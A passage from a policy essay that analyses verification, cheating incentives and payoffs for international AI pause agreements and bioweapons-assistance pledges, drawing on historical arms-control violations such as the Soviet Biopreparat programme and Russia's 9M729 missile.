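Plan A's pause would last about five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Much of the difference arises because Plan A would send new chips to audited sites, which would mostly limit a cheater to the chips it hid at the start. In Gan's model, the cheater's computing power grows with everyone else's.

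Gan's equations give catch-up times for a cheater that is six months behind, has 1.5 percent of the leader's computing power and learns nothing from the leader. If its hidden computing power doubles every six months, the cheater needs 21 months when it begins at the start of a pause, but only about eight when it begins two years later. If its computing power never grows, it needs 41 months whenever it begins. Controlling the chip supply can therefore stop the catch-up time from shrinking, as well as make cheating harder to hide.

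Algorithms can keep improving despite the pledge. Publishing all research would help a hidden project make better use of its chips, so the AI Futures Project would raise the ceiling mainly by adding chips and would hold back progress in algorithms, which, unlike chips, leak. Alexander also warns that a dangerous model might one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Nobody could then verify compliance, because any country could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

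Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports account for fewer than half of these 660,000. The smuggled stock may already be larger than the hidden project in the scenario, though it would be only about a third of one percent of the world's chips in 2029. The comparison also somewhat understates what inspectors could find under Plan A, because American officials tracking smuggled chips have no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

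Monitoring could be much cheaper than Gan assumes. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, monitoring takes more than half of what each country gains from the agreement, even on the first day. But neither figure includes the harm a country might suffer if inspectors learn its military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their own draft.

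### A fixed limit or a rising one

The same hidden data centre would matter more under MIRI's agreement than under Plan A. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a cheater used 40 percent of that capacity, the 500,000 chips in the Plan A scenario would reach MIRI's limit in under an hour and a half. Even 1,000 chips would reach it in about a month, so a state could break the pledge from a fairly small building.

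Under MIRI's agreement, a single training run just over the limit would do little harm, because better models already exist and people could keep using them. The danger grows if the cheating continues for years, because legal models would stay roughly where they were and any progress beyond them would add to the hidden project's lead. Under Plan A, legal models keep improving until the mid-2030s, and the complying state can use them to defend itself. A hidden project would have to surpass those improving models, so a cheater might work for years and gain only what it could have had legally.

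MIRI's ban on research would slow a hidden project by leaving it fewer new algorithms to borrow. The project would also need researchers willing to break the law and keep quiet about it, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find such researchers.

Plan A carries more risk if a country breaks the deal openly, because it leaves both countries with huge numbers of chips that they could switch from serving customers to training. To deter this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other tried to break out. That threat is useful against data centres whose locations both sides know, but like other forms of sabotage, it doesn't work against a data centre that the other side hasn't found.

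### What a brief pause alone costs

Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 gives some idea of how much a country loses from a short restraint that its rival doesn't match. The AI Futures Project estimates the delay's effect at two to three days, or about 3 percent of a three-month lead over China. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The loss is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

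Waiting before using each new model for research sets a country back further, because the delay recurs with every generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

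If every American company waited 60 days and China did not, the delay would use up about half of an eight-month lead, or more than all of a three-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

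A year-long pause by the leader alone could improve safety more than these short delays. In Gan's model, it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as much as a year-long pause by both countries (27 percent). But this assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes. If the follower's programme also stays dangerous until it finishes, the leader gives up its whole lead and cuts the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

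Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could not sustain alone. Lifland still favors a US pause on AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

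An American pause of this kind would carry less risk of deception than a pledge because it would not rely on a Chinese promise. The United States could keep watching Chinese models and resume training when they came close to its own. It would be surprised only if outsiders could not see China's best models.

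## The Soviet biological weapons programme and limits on AI help with bioweapons

The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while bound by a treaty that banned such weapons. The United States kept the treaty and had no firm proof of the Soviet violation for well over a decade. People who distrust AI pledges often cite this case, and R Street concludes from it that the cheater in such cases gains "a distinct edge". The deception was as thorough as R Street says, but it is much harder to show that the United States would have been better off with biological weapons of its own.

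### A weapon the United States had already given up

The American decision came before the treaty. In October 1969, staff of President Richard Nixon's National Security Council summarised a review of the subject. They considered biological weapons unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliation in kind "could not be timely or effective", because it would take time to notice an attack and strike back, and more time for the disease to spread.

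The staff wrote that the United States could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating weapons, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the last option, and the Joint Chiefs might have backed one of the others. The staff wrote that the threat "does not demand an actual capability".

Nixon chose defensive research on November 25, 1969. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced every method of biological warfare, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was to keep monitoring what other countries did. The decision did not depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. Nixon's advisers had judged that S, the payoff for complying alone, was higher than P, the payoff when neither side complies, and this was a harmony game at least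 for the United States.

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to a congressional committee, describes how negotiators weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain's draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, and when it negotiated the final text with the United States, they removed both provisions. The convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Each country had to rely on its own spies to find out whether others were complying.

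### How the Soviet Union hid its programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict ordering the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would apply modern biotechnology to weapons. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could start mass-producing weapons within a year of being ordered to. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the standard history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the workforce at 65,000.

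Few of those people knew the programme's overall purpose. According to Zilinskas, the programme was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to show how slowly the outside world worked out what had happened. An émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours that October. American analysts then rechecked their satellite images and radio intercepts from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the facility, but the Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat.

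Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted the American version. In 1989 he still told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet one. Moscow did not let him visit until 1992. His team's study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the facility, matching the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died further along the same line.

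That settled where the anthrax came from, but not what the facility was doing. Meselson thought that no more than a gram had escaped, and perhaps only a few milligrams, an amount that could have come from the defensive research the treaty allows. American intelligence analysts thought that pounds of it must have escaped.

Defectors ended the argument about whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992.

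Even then, Leitenberg says, Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though American and British leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Soviet documents published in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show the leadership debating the cover-up.

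Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the accident happened, privately admitted the violation to President George Bush in February 1992. In May he said publicly, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He banned the programme, and in September Russia promised to open its military laboratories to visitors. Talks on how to do this broke down in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

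The United States heard the first rumour of a violation four and a half years after the treaty took effect, had a well-placed witness after 14 years and got a confession after 17. If detection were that slow, an AI pledge with a 12-month response window would be useless.

### What the United States lost

The best evidence about American exposure is how the United States responded when it suspected Soviet violations. Throughout the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, and the Bush administration had Pasechnik's account, but neither rebuilt an arsenal. Either could have stopped complying if it believed that complying alone was hurting the United States.

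The United States' reasons for giving up biological weapons in 1969 still held. Its nuclear weapons already gave Moscow strong reason not to start a biological war, and biological weapons would have been a slow and clumsy way to retaliate. An American programme would also have risked an accident like the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

The Soviet arsenal was less useful against the United States than its size suggests. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Europe and China would have been the targets. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), an account of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of disease. Former Soviet scientists gave Leitenberg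 and Zilinskas similar accounts, but none had a high enough clearance to have seen the war plans.

A better complaint is that the deception left the West badly defended. Zilinskas thinks every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. The staff who advised Nixon had known of no country that considered these weapons important to its security, and had expected defensive research to need "only a very limited program". If Washington had known about Biopreparat, it would presumably have spent far more on vaccines, medical stocks and ways to detect an outbreak.

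But the treaty allowed all of that. The United States was underprepared because it had been fooled, and perhaps because it had not guarded against being fooled. It could have corrected this without making any weapons. Comparing P with S can hide such choices, because S is higher for a complying state with good defences than for one with poor defences.

The Soviet collapse also created a danger that bioweapons scientists might sell their knowledge to anybody. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, and more than half of its scientific staff left after 1991. Leitenberg writes that virtually no proliferation seems to have taken place, and American and European money helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas say one must assume that the old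 programme's strains are still in the closed military laboratories.

These dangers count toward the total loss, R minus S, but barely affect exposure. An American arsenal would not have made Soviet freezers any safer, and it would have added American stocks and experts to the world's supply.

The Soviet programme also damaged the treaty. R Street points out that South Africa and Iraq had secret programmes too, and American governments still question Russia's compliance. No one can quantify the damage to a treaty when one of its main drafters ignores it for two decades, but part of it is that people now cite the treaty as a reason not to sign any agreement on AI.

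So the United States lost a good deal because the Soviets cheated, but very little because it complied itself. R Street treats these two losses as the same. A country without nuclear weapons, or within range of Soviet bombers, would have had more to fear, though it is not obvious that a biological arsenal would have protected it.

### Why Soviet leaders cheated

The Soviet Union does not seem to have gained much either. It spent heavily on weapons that could not frighten anyone while they were secret, and the only people they are known to have killed in those years were Soviet citizens. Some defence ministry officials had said as early as the late 1960s that such weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

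Zilinskas attributes the decision largely to the ambitions of individuals. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, wanted to save and enlarge it. Leonid Brezhnev had little interest in military questions and left them to the generals.

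This makes it harder to predict cheating from a country's payoffs. The temptation to cheat, T minus R, may be negative for the state but strongly positive for a scientist and a general who can get the state to cheat.

Many Soviet officials also believed, or at least heard, that the Americans were cheating. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still working on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over but would not necessarily have passed this on.

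American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the biological programme was continuing in secret. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) tells part of this story, describing how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans, passed on the same falsehood. According to Leitenberg, the White House and the CIA did not find out about the deception until early 1971, and the operation he describes stopped by the middle of that year.

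Historians disagree about how much harm this did, and Leitenberg has described it differently over time. In their 2012 book, he and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and thought it might have reinforced what Soviet leaders already believed. The Bangor Daily News reports their view that Soviet officials appear to have produced more of one anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was making it too.

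Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews with former officials and scientists, the disinformation had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention the disinformation, although they date only from 1986 onwards, 15 years after the decision. The false reports may have made the programme somewhat bigger without causing it.

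A Soviet planner who believed them would have seen a choice between P (both sides cheat) and S (complying while the rival cheats), with R (both sides comply) no longer available. Threatening to punish such a planner does little good. Letting the health minister's party look around properly might have done more good.

### What a pledge on AI help would require

The 1972 treaty still forbids the United States and China from making biological weapons. A pledge on AI would instead cover what each country's developers let their models do for other people. Both governments would promise to ensure that AI companies block any serious help with making such weapons. McGuire generally distrusts Chinese promises on AI, but thinks that dealing with this danger will require cooperation in the long run.

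The pledge's requirements would depend on who has the model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can train it to refuse to help with bioweapons, use a second program to check questions and answers, close suspicious accounts, and fix newly discovered weaknesses. It can also give vetted vaccine researchers more freedom than unvetted users.

None of that works once a company has published a model's weights, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing and the company can't withdraw it. Precautions therefore have to come before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, then try to remove the model's safeguards as an attacker would, and keep the weights private if the result looks dangerous. OpenAI ran a test of this sort before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

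Filtering a model's training data may not be enough to stop it from helping with bioweapons. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot filtered its training data. Hacking is a different field, but the result is a reason not to accept a filtered data set as proof of compliance.

American developers have mostly acted under their own policies. Anthropic, for instance, introduced stricter protections against help with biological and similar weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A California law signed that September, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. The law lets the companies decide how good their safeguards must be.

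In China, TC260's September 2025 safety framework named the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk of AI, but the framework is non-binding guidance. China's binding AI rules grew out of controls on online content. They give officials considerable power over what chatbots tell the Chinese public, but it is less clear that they give officials power over what foreigners do with downloaded models.

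That difference would matter in a negotiation, because the best Chinese models are largely open-weight and the best American ones are closed. A strict pledge would require little change from American companies, but it might require Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, which is how many of them win users abroad.

### If the rival releases unprotected models

If a state signs the pledge but lets its companies release models that will help anyone make bioweapons, it endangers itself as well as everyone else. A terrorist group can use the models from any country, and epidemics spread across borders.

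Let k be what safeguards cost a state, including lost customers and honest biologists whose questions go unanswered. Let h be the expected harm to each state when one country's models are unprotected. If both countries' models are unprotected, the second set adds a further harm of mh, where m lies between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

- R = −k
- T = −h
- P = −(1 + m)h
- S = −k − h

Temptation is then k − h, exposure is k − mh, and the total loss from being cheated is h. The numbers in the table are invented.

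| | Temptation (T−R) | Exposure (P−S) | Total loss (R−S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguards, second release as harmful as the first (k=1, h=10, m=1) | −9 | −9 | 10 |
| Cheap safeguards, second release half as harmful (k=1, h=10, m=0.5) | −9 | −4 | 10 |
| Cheap safeguards, second release adds nothing (k=1, h=10, m=0) | −9 | 1 | 10 |
| Costly safeguards, second release half as harmful (k=6, h=10, m=0.5) | −4 | 1 | 10 |

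In the first two rows, the complying state would only hurt itself by dropping its safeguards. In the third, it would gain a little, because attackers already have all the help they could want and its filters inconvenience only honest users. Exposure can never exceed k, however terrible the attack, because k is the most a state can save by dropping its safeguards.

Which row applies depends on how the complying side's models compare with the unprotected ones. The leading closed models are about three to eight months ahead of the best models anyone can download. If American companies removed the protections from their newest models because a Chinese company had released a weaker model without any, they would give attackers a better model than the one already available, and m would be well above zero. For an older American model that is no more capable than the unprotected Chinese one, m is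 close to zero. A sensible pledge might let a country relax the protections on such older models and keep them on anything stronger.

The last row is closer to China's position if complying means giving up open releases. China would then have some reason to stop complying once it saw the United States cheat. It would still prefer to comply if it thought the United States was more than 20 percent likely to comply. Negotiators could lower k by allowing open releases that pass a strict test instead of banning them.

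This sort of cheating is hard to hide, because the other government can download the model on the day it comes out and test what it will do. But everyone else can download it too, so early discovery does little good. If a company quietly weakened the filters on a closed model, outsiders might need weeks of probing to notice, but the company could restore them in an afternoon.

A government might also cheat because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. If it estimates h at 0.5 and k at 1, it expects to gain 0.5 by ignoring the pledge. If h is really 10, it loses 9 and its rival loses 10.

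### If the rival uses AI for its own weapons

A state could also keep every safeguard on its public models and secretly use an unrestricted one to design biological weapons. This would repeat the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme with better tools. It would violate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention regardless of the AI pledge's terms.

It would make no sense for the complying state to respond by dropping the safeguards on its own public models. Doing so would not affect the rival's laboratories and would help terrorists. With k at 1 and h at 10, the state would save 1 and lose 10.

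The reply in kind would be a weapons programme of its own. If that brought a military benefit g, cost c, and exposed the state to an expected harm a from its own accidents and thefts, exposure would be

g − c − a.

If g and c are 1 and a is 2, exposure is −2. It stays at −2 even if the complying state loses 50 to the rival's programme, because g already includes any part of that loss that its own arsenal would recover.

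Nixon's advisers thought g was close to zero. AI could weaken some of their reasons if it made biological weapons more predictable or easier to control, but a nuclear power could still punish an attacker it can identify.

They were more worried about an attacker the United States could not identify. A clandestine attack, they wrote, might "kill large segments of the U.S. population" without anyone knowing who had done it. This is the worst case for a state whose rival has deceived it with AI's help, and the total loss could be immense. But neither a biological nor a nuclear arsenal is any use against an unknown enemy. Early warning of outbreaks, quick vaccine production and better methods of tracing an attack would all help, and a state can have them all while keeping the pledge.

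Defenders will want good AI for that work, so a pledge should let approved researchers use models with fewer restrictions. Nixon's memorandum made a similar exception, allowing research into offensive methods where it was needed to plan a defence. But a cheater would also use such an exception as cover. After dozens of people died at Sverdlovsk, scientists still argued for years about whether the facility could have been doing permitted work.

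AI might make the next secret biological weapons programme harder to find. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it took an accident and two defectors to expose it. If AI did some of the scientists' work, a programme would need fewer of them, so fewer people could defect. It would still need laboratories, equipment and staff who handle dangerous material, all of which inspectors could look for. But an AI pledge aimed at what companies offer the public would not give inspectors a right of entry, and the negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left that right out too.

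## What other broken arms agreements cost the states that complied

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden unusually well. In four other well-known cases, the complying governments learned much sooner that something was wrong, but then took years to respond effectively. These cases are Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War, Japan's departure from the naval treaties, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. The same four questions apply to each: what the complying side gave up, how long the cheating stayed hidden, what the cheater gained, and what it took to repair the damage.

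### Iklé's question

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?" Officials were preoccupied with detecting violations, but Iklé pointed out that a government tempted to cheat also considers what would happen if it were caught. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that such a government will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

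Four things might follow detection, according to Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*:

- World opinion might turn against the cheater.
- The injured country might respond politically.
- It might rearm enough to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement.
- It might go further and leave the cheater worse off than that.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, or from political penalties, because the injured government would have other policies it did not want to disrupt. Restoring the military balance might not deter a cheater either, since it would gain if undetected and be no worse off than if it had complied if caught. Iklé therefore thought deterrence required the injured country to show it would spend more on arms and risk a faster arms race.

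Restoration leaves the cheater with P, the payoff when both sides break the pledge. This penalizes a cheater that prefers a working pledge, R, to no pledge, but not a government that wants the agreement to end.

American officials later adopted a standard that answers part of Iklé's question. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The standard allows for small breaches. As Roberts explains, some Soviet cheating would cast doubt on Soviet leaders' honesty without changing any basic assumption about American security. But "in time to respond" has to include the time a government needs to decide how to respond and rebuild its forces.

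### Germany after Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000. It also barred Germany from having aircraft, heavy artillery, armoured vehicles, submarines and chemical weapons, according to the historian Ian Ona Johnson in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*. These limits applied only to Germany, so Britain and France gave up nothing comparable.

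The Allies also had inspectors in Germany. About 200 officers toured its forts and factories for seven years, Time's *Momentous Transition* reported when they left. In an inspection of almost 800 visits that began in September 1924, they found that Germany had revived its forbidden General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had not surrendered all its surplus weapons. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, concludes that the inspectors missed many details but no important evasion between 1923 and 1927.

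At first the Allies acted on what they found, staying in the northern Rhineland for a year after they were due to leave in January 1925. Their resolve then weakened. Burns and Urquidi write that France wanted complete compliance, while Britain was impatient to end the inspections. The last inspectors left on January 31, 1927, with a dispute over German fortifications still unsettled. Parts of their report stayed secret until 1933, when a Belgian senator had them published. According to a news report, Papers Past's *Germany’s Obligations*, the published parts described hidden arms, a militarised police force and military training for young people.

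The inspectors had no access to what Germany was doing in the Soviet Union. Johnson writes that the German army began investing in a large aircraft factory outside Moscow in 1922 and leased an air base at Lipetsk, in southern Russia, in 1925. Hundreds of German pilots, mechanics and observers went there over the next three years, and six of Germany's seven aircraft manufacturers signed contracts to develop prototypes to test there. The Manchester Guardian exposed part of the cooperation in December 1926, but the inspectors still left Germany the following month.

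Secret rearmament gave Germany designs, trained officers and experience with modern weapons, but not an army that could defeat France. Adolf Hitler built that army largely in the open, announcing an air force and conscription in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's.

Johnson considers the partnership between Germany and the Soviet Union a significant cause of the Second World War, and the earlier secret work must have made open rearmament quicker. But Britain and France still had more than four years between Hitler's announcement of rearmament and the war. The treaty did not stop them from arming, so their exposure was close to zero, though their total loss was enormous. For years British governments had planned on the assumption that no major war would come within a decade, which was easier to believe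 while Germany was supposed to be disarmed.

### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan to 315,000. The United States scrapped most of a large battleship programme already under construction. It also agreed not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, which made both harder to defend against Japan.

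R Street argues that when Japan left the treaty, the other navies discovered they had organised themselves around limits their adversary no longer recognised. It says the treaty "merely reorganized" the naval competition in favour of the country willing to defect.

Japan cheated by building some cruisers heavier than it declared, but its main step was to give notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so the other navies had two years' warning. Japan began building the giant battleship Yamato in 1937 and concealed its size, but by then Japan was no longer bound by the treaty. The United States, Britain and France suspected that Japan was building very large ships. When Japan refused to give assurances, they used an escape clause in a newer treaty to raise their own limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons per battleship in 1938. The first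 American ship of the new size, the Iowa, entered service in February 1943.

The five-year wait for a battleship supports R Street's argument. A navy can't recover quickly after a treaty has barred it from building battleships for a decade. Japan had conquered much of Southeast Asia by the time the Iowa was ready.

However, the treaty caused only part of the American weakness. Congress did not authorise a navy of full treaty strength until March 1934, 12 years after the Washington treaty. Japan, meanwhile, had built close to its limits. The United States could have built more cruisers, destroyers and submarines without breaking any promise, but chose to save the money. The ban on new fortifications ended with the treaty, but in 1939 the House of Representatives refused to pay for improvements to the harbour at Guam.

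Treaties may encourage this sort of neglect. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, similarly argued in the Reagan years that quarrels over Soviet violations distracted Americans from the state of their own forces after two decades of arms control. But it is hard to say how much the naval treaty changed. Congress had little appetite for a naval race in the 1920s and even less money for one in the Depression, so without a treaty Japan might have come closer to matching the American fleet. Japanese naval officers did not think the three-fifths limit favored their country. Johnson lists Japan's unequal treatment in the naval system among the causes of its tension with its former allies.

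The United States could recover from its mistakes more easily than most countries. In July 1940 Congress approved enlarging the fleet by about 70 percent, and American shipyards later outbuilt Japan's many times over. That capacity made the loss temporary, but it did not help the garrisons in Guam and the Philippines.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences. Each could build new radars to warn of a missile attack, but only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country might guide interceptors. The Soviet Union built a large radar inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space.

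American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, while it was under construction. A CIA report of June 1986 correctly concluded that it was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early warning system, and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and be near transport, according to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) explains that a site on the northern edge of the country would have been legal, but the weather was brutal and there was nothing there to support construction. In December 1986, a Communist Party official admitted in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

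Americans disagreed about how much the violation mattered. The U.S. government (1988) called it very serious because such radars take years to build and are essential to a nationwide defence. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also included missile-tracking radars among the violations it considered militarily significant. Michael Krepon, however, points out in Arms Control Wonk that an enemy could quickly destroy such a large installation in wartime.

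The long construction time also helped the United States. The radar took years to build, and interceptors for it would have taken years more, so the United States had a long time to respond. The Soviet Union never finished the radar, so the United States lost little militarily. It had closed its only missile defence site in 1976, which suggests that it did not think it was giving up much by complying.

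The Soviet Union bore most of the burden of correcting the violation. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States observed the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States refused to bargain. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States had declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone and had threatened to treat the violation as grounds for leaving the treaty. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and workers had begun taking down the 30-storey structure by the following May, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

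The violation also hurt Soviet interests by strengthening the case for Reagan's missile defence programme. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, that argument for the programme disappeared once the Soviets admitted the violation.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, but both kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft. On-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020).

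Russia probably began to develop the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* relays the American explanation of how it disguised the tests:

1. Russia fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft.
2. It fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.
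3. Together, the tests gave it a mobile land-based missile that could fly the forbidden distance.

Russia denied all this and maintained the missile's range was under 480 kilometres. American officials had concerns by 2008 but did not formally accuse Russia until July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that intelligence agencies may have disagreed about the missile's capability, or that the decisive long-range test came late.

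Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by the end of 2018, according to an American compliance report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. The missile's military value was disputed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Russia for Banned Missile* reported that General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, told Congress in March 2017 that Russia had deployed it to threaten NATO. Earlier that year James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, had said the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though it increased the risk to American allies and could undermine other agreements.

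The United States lost little in Europe by not having land-based missiles, because its weapons at sea and in the air could hit similar targets. It would also have struggled to deploy land-based missiles. Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, told senators that the violation freed the United States from the treaty, but that new missiles would be controversial in Germany, the Netherlands and elsewhere.

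In Asia, the United States was at a disadvantage because China had never signed the INF Treaty and had many missiles of the types it banned. Trump gave this as a second reason for withdrawing. The United States would have faced this disadvantage even if Russia had complied fully.

The United States responded slowly at first and then quickly. Congress authorised $58 million for countermeasures in the 2018 budget year. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019, and 16 days later it tested a ground-launched version of its Tomahawk cruise missile. It could test so soon because it already had the missile. But it didn't send a launcher for such missiles overseas until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines.

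A violation that is militarily insignificant for one party can be significant for another. Ukraine, which was also bound by the treaty as a successor to the Soviet Union, may have lost more than the United States did. A Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source said that one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Russia had other missiles that could reach the same targets, but analysts told Reuters that it could fire the 9M729 from safer places deep inside Russia and from different directions, which makes air defence harder.

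### Why some losses were larger than others

In all three cases of secret cheating, more time passed after the first detection than before it.

| | Hidden for | Main response | Delay after first detection or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Up to 2 years (1920–22) | War, 1939 | 17 years |
| Japan's exit | Not hidden | Larger battleships, 1938 | 3 to 4 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 3 years | Soviet promise to dismantle, 1989 | 6 years |
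| 9M729 missile | About 3 years | American withdrawal, 2019 | 11 years |

The dates are approximate, and each government took some action in the meantime. The German row starts in September 1922, when the Allies sent Germany a list of unmet obligations, and does not cover individual projects such as Lipetsk. Still, better detection alone would not have helped much in any of these cases.

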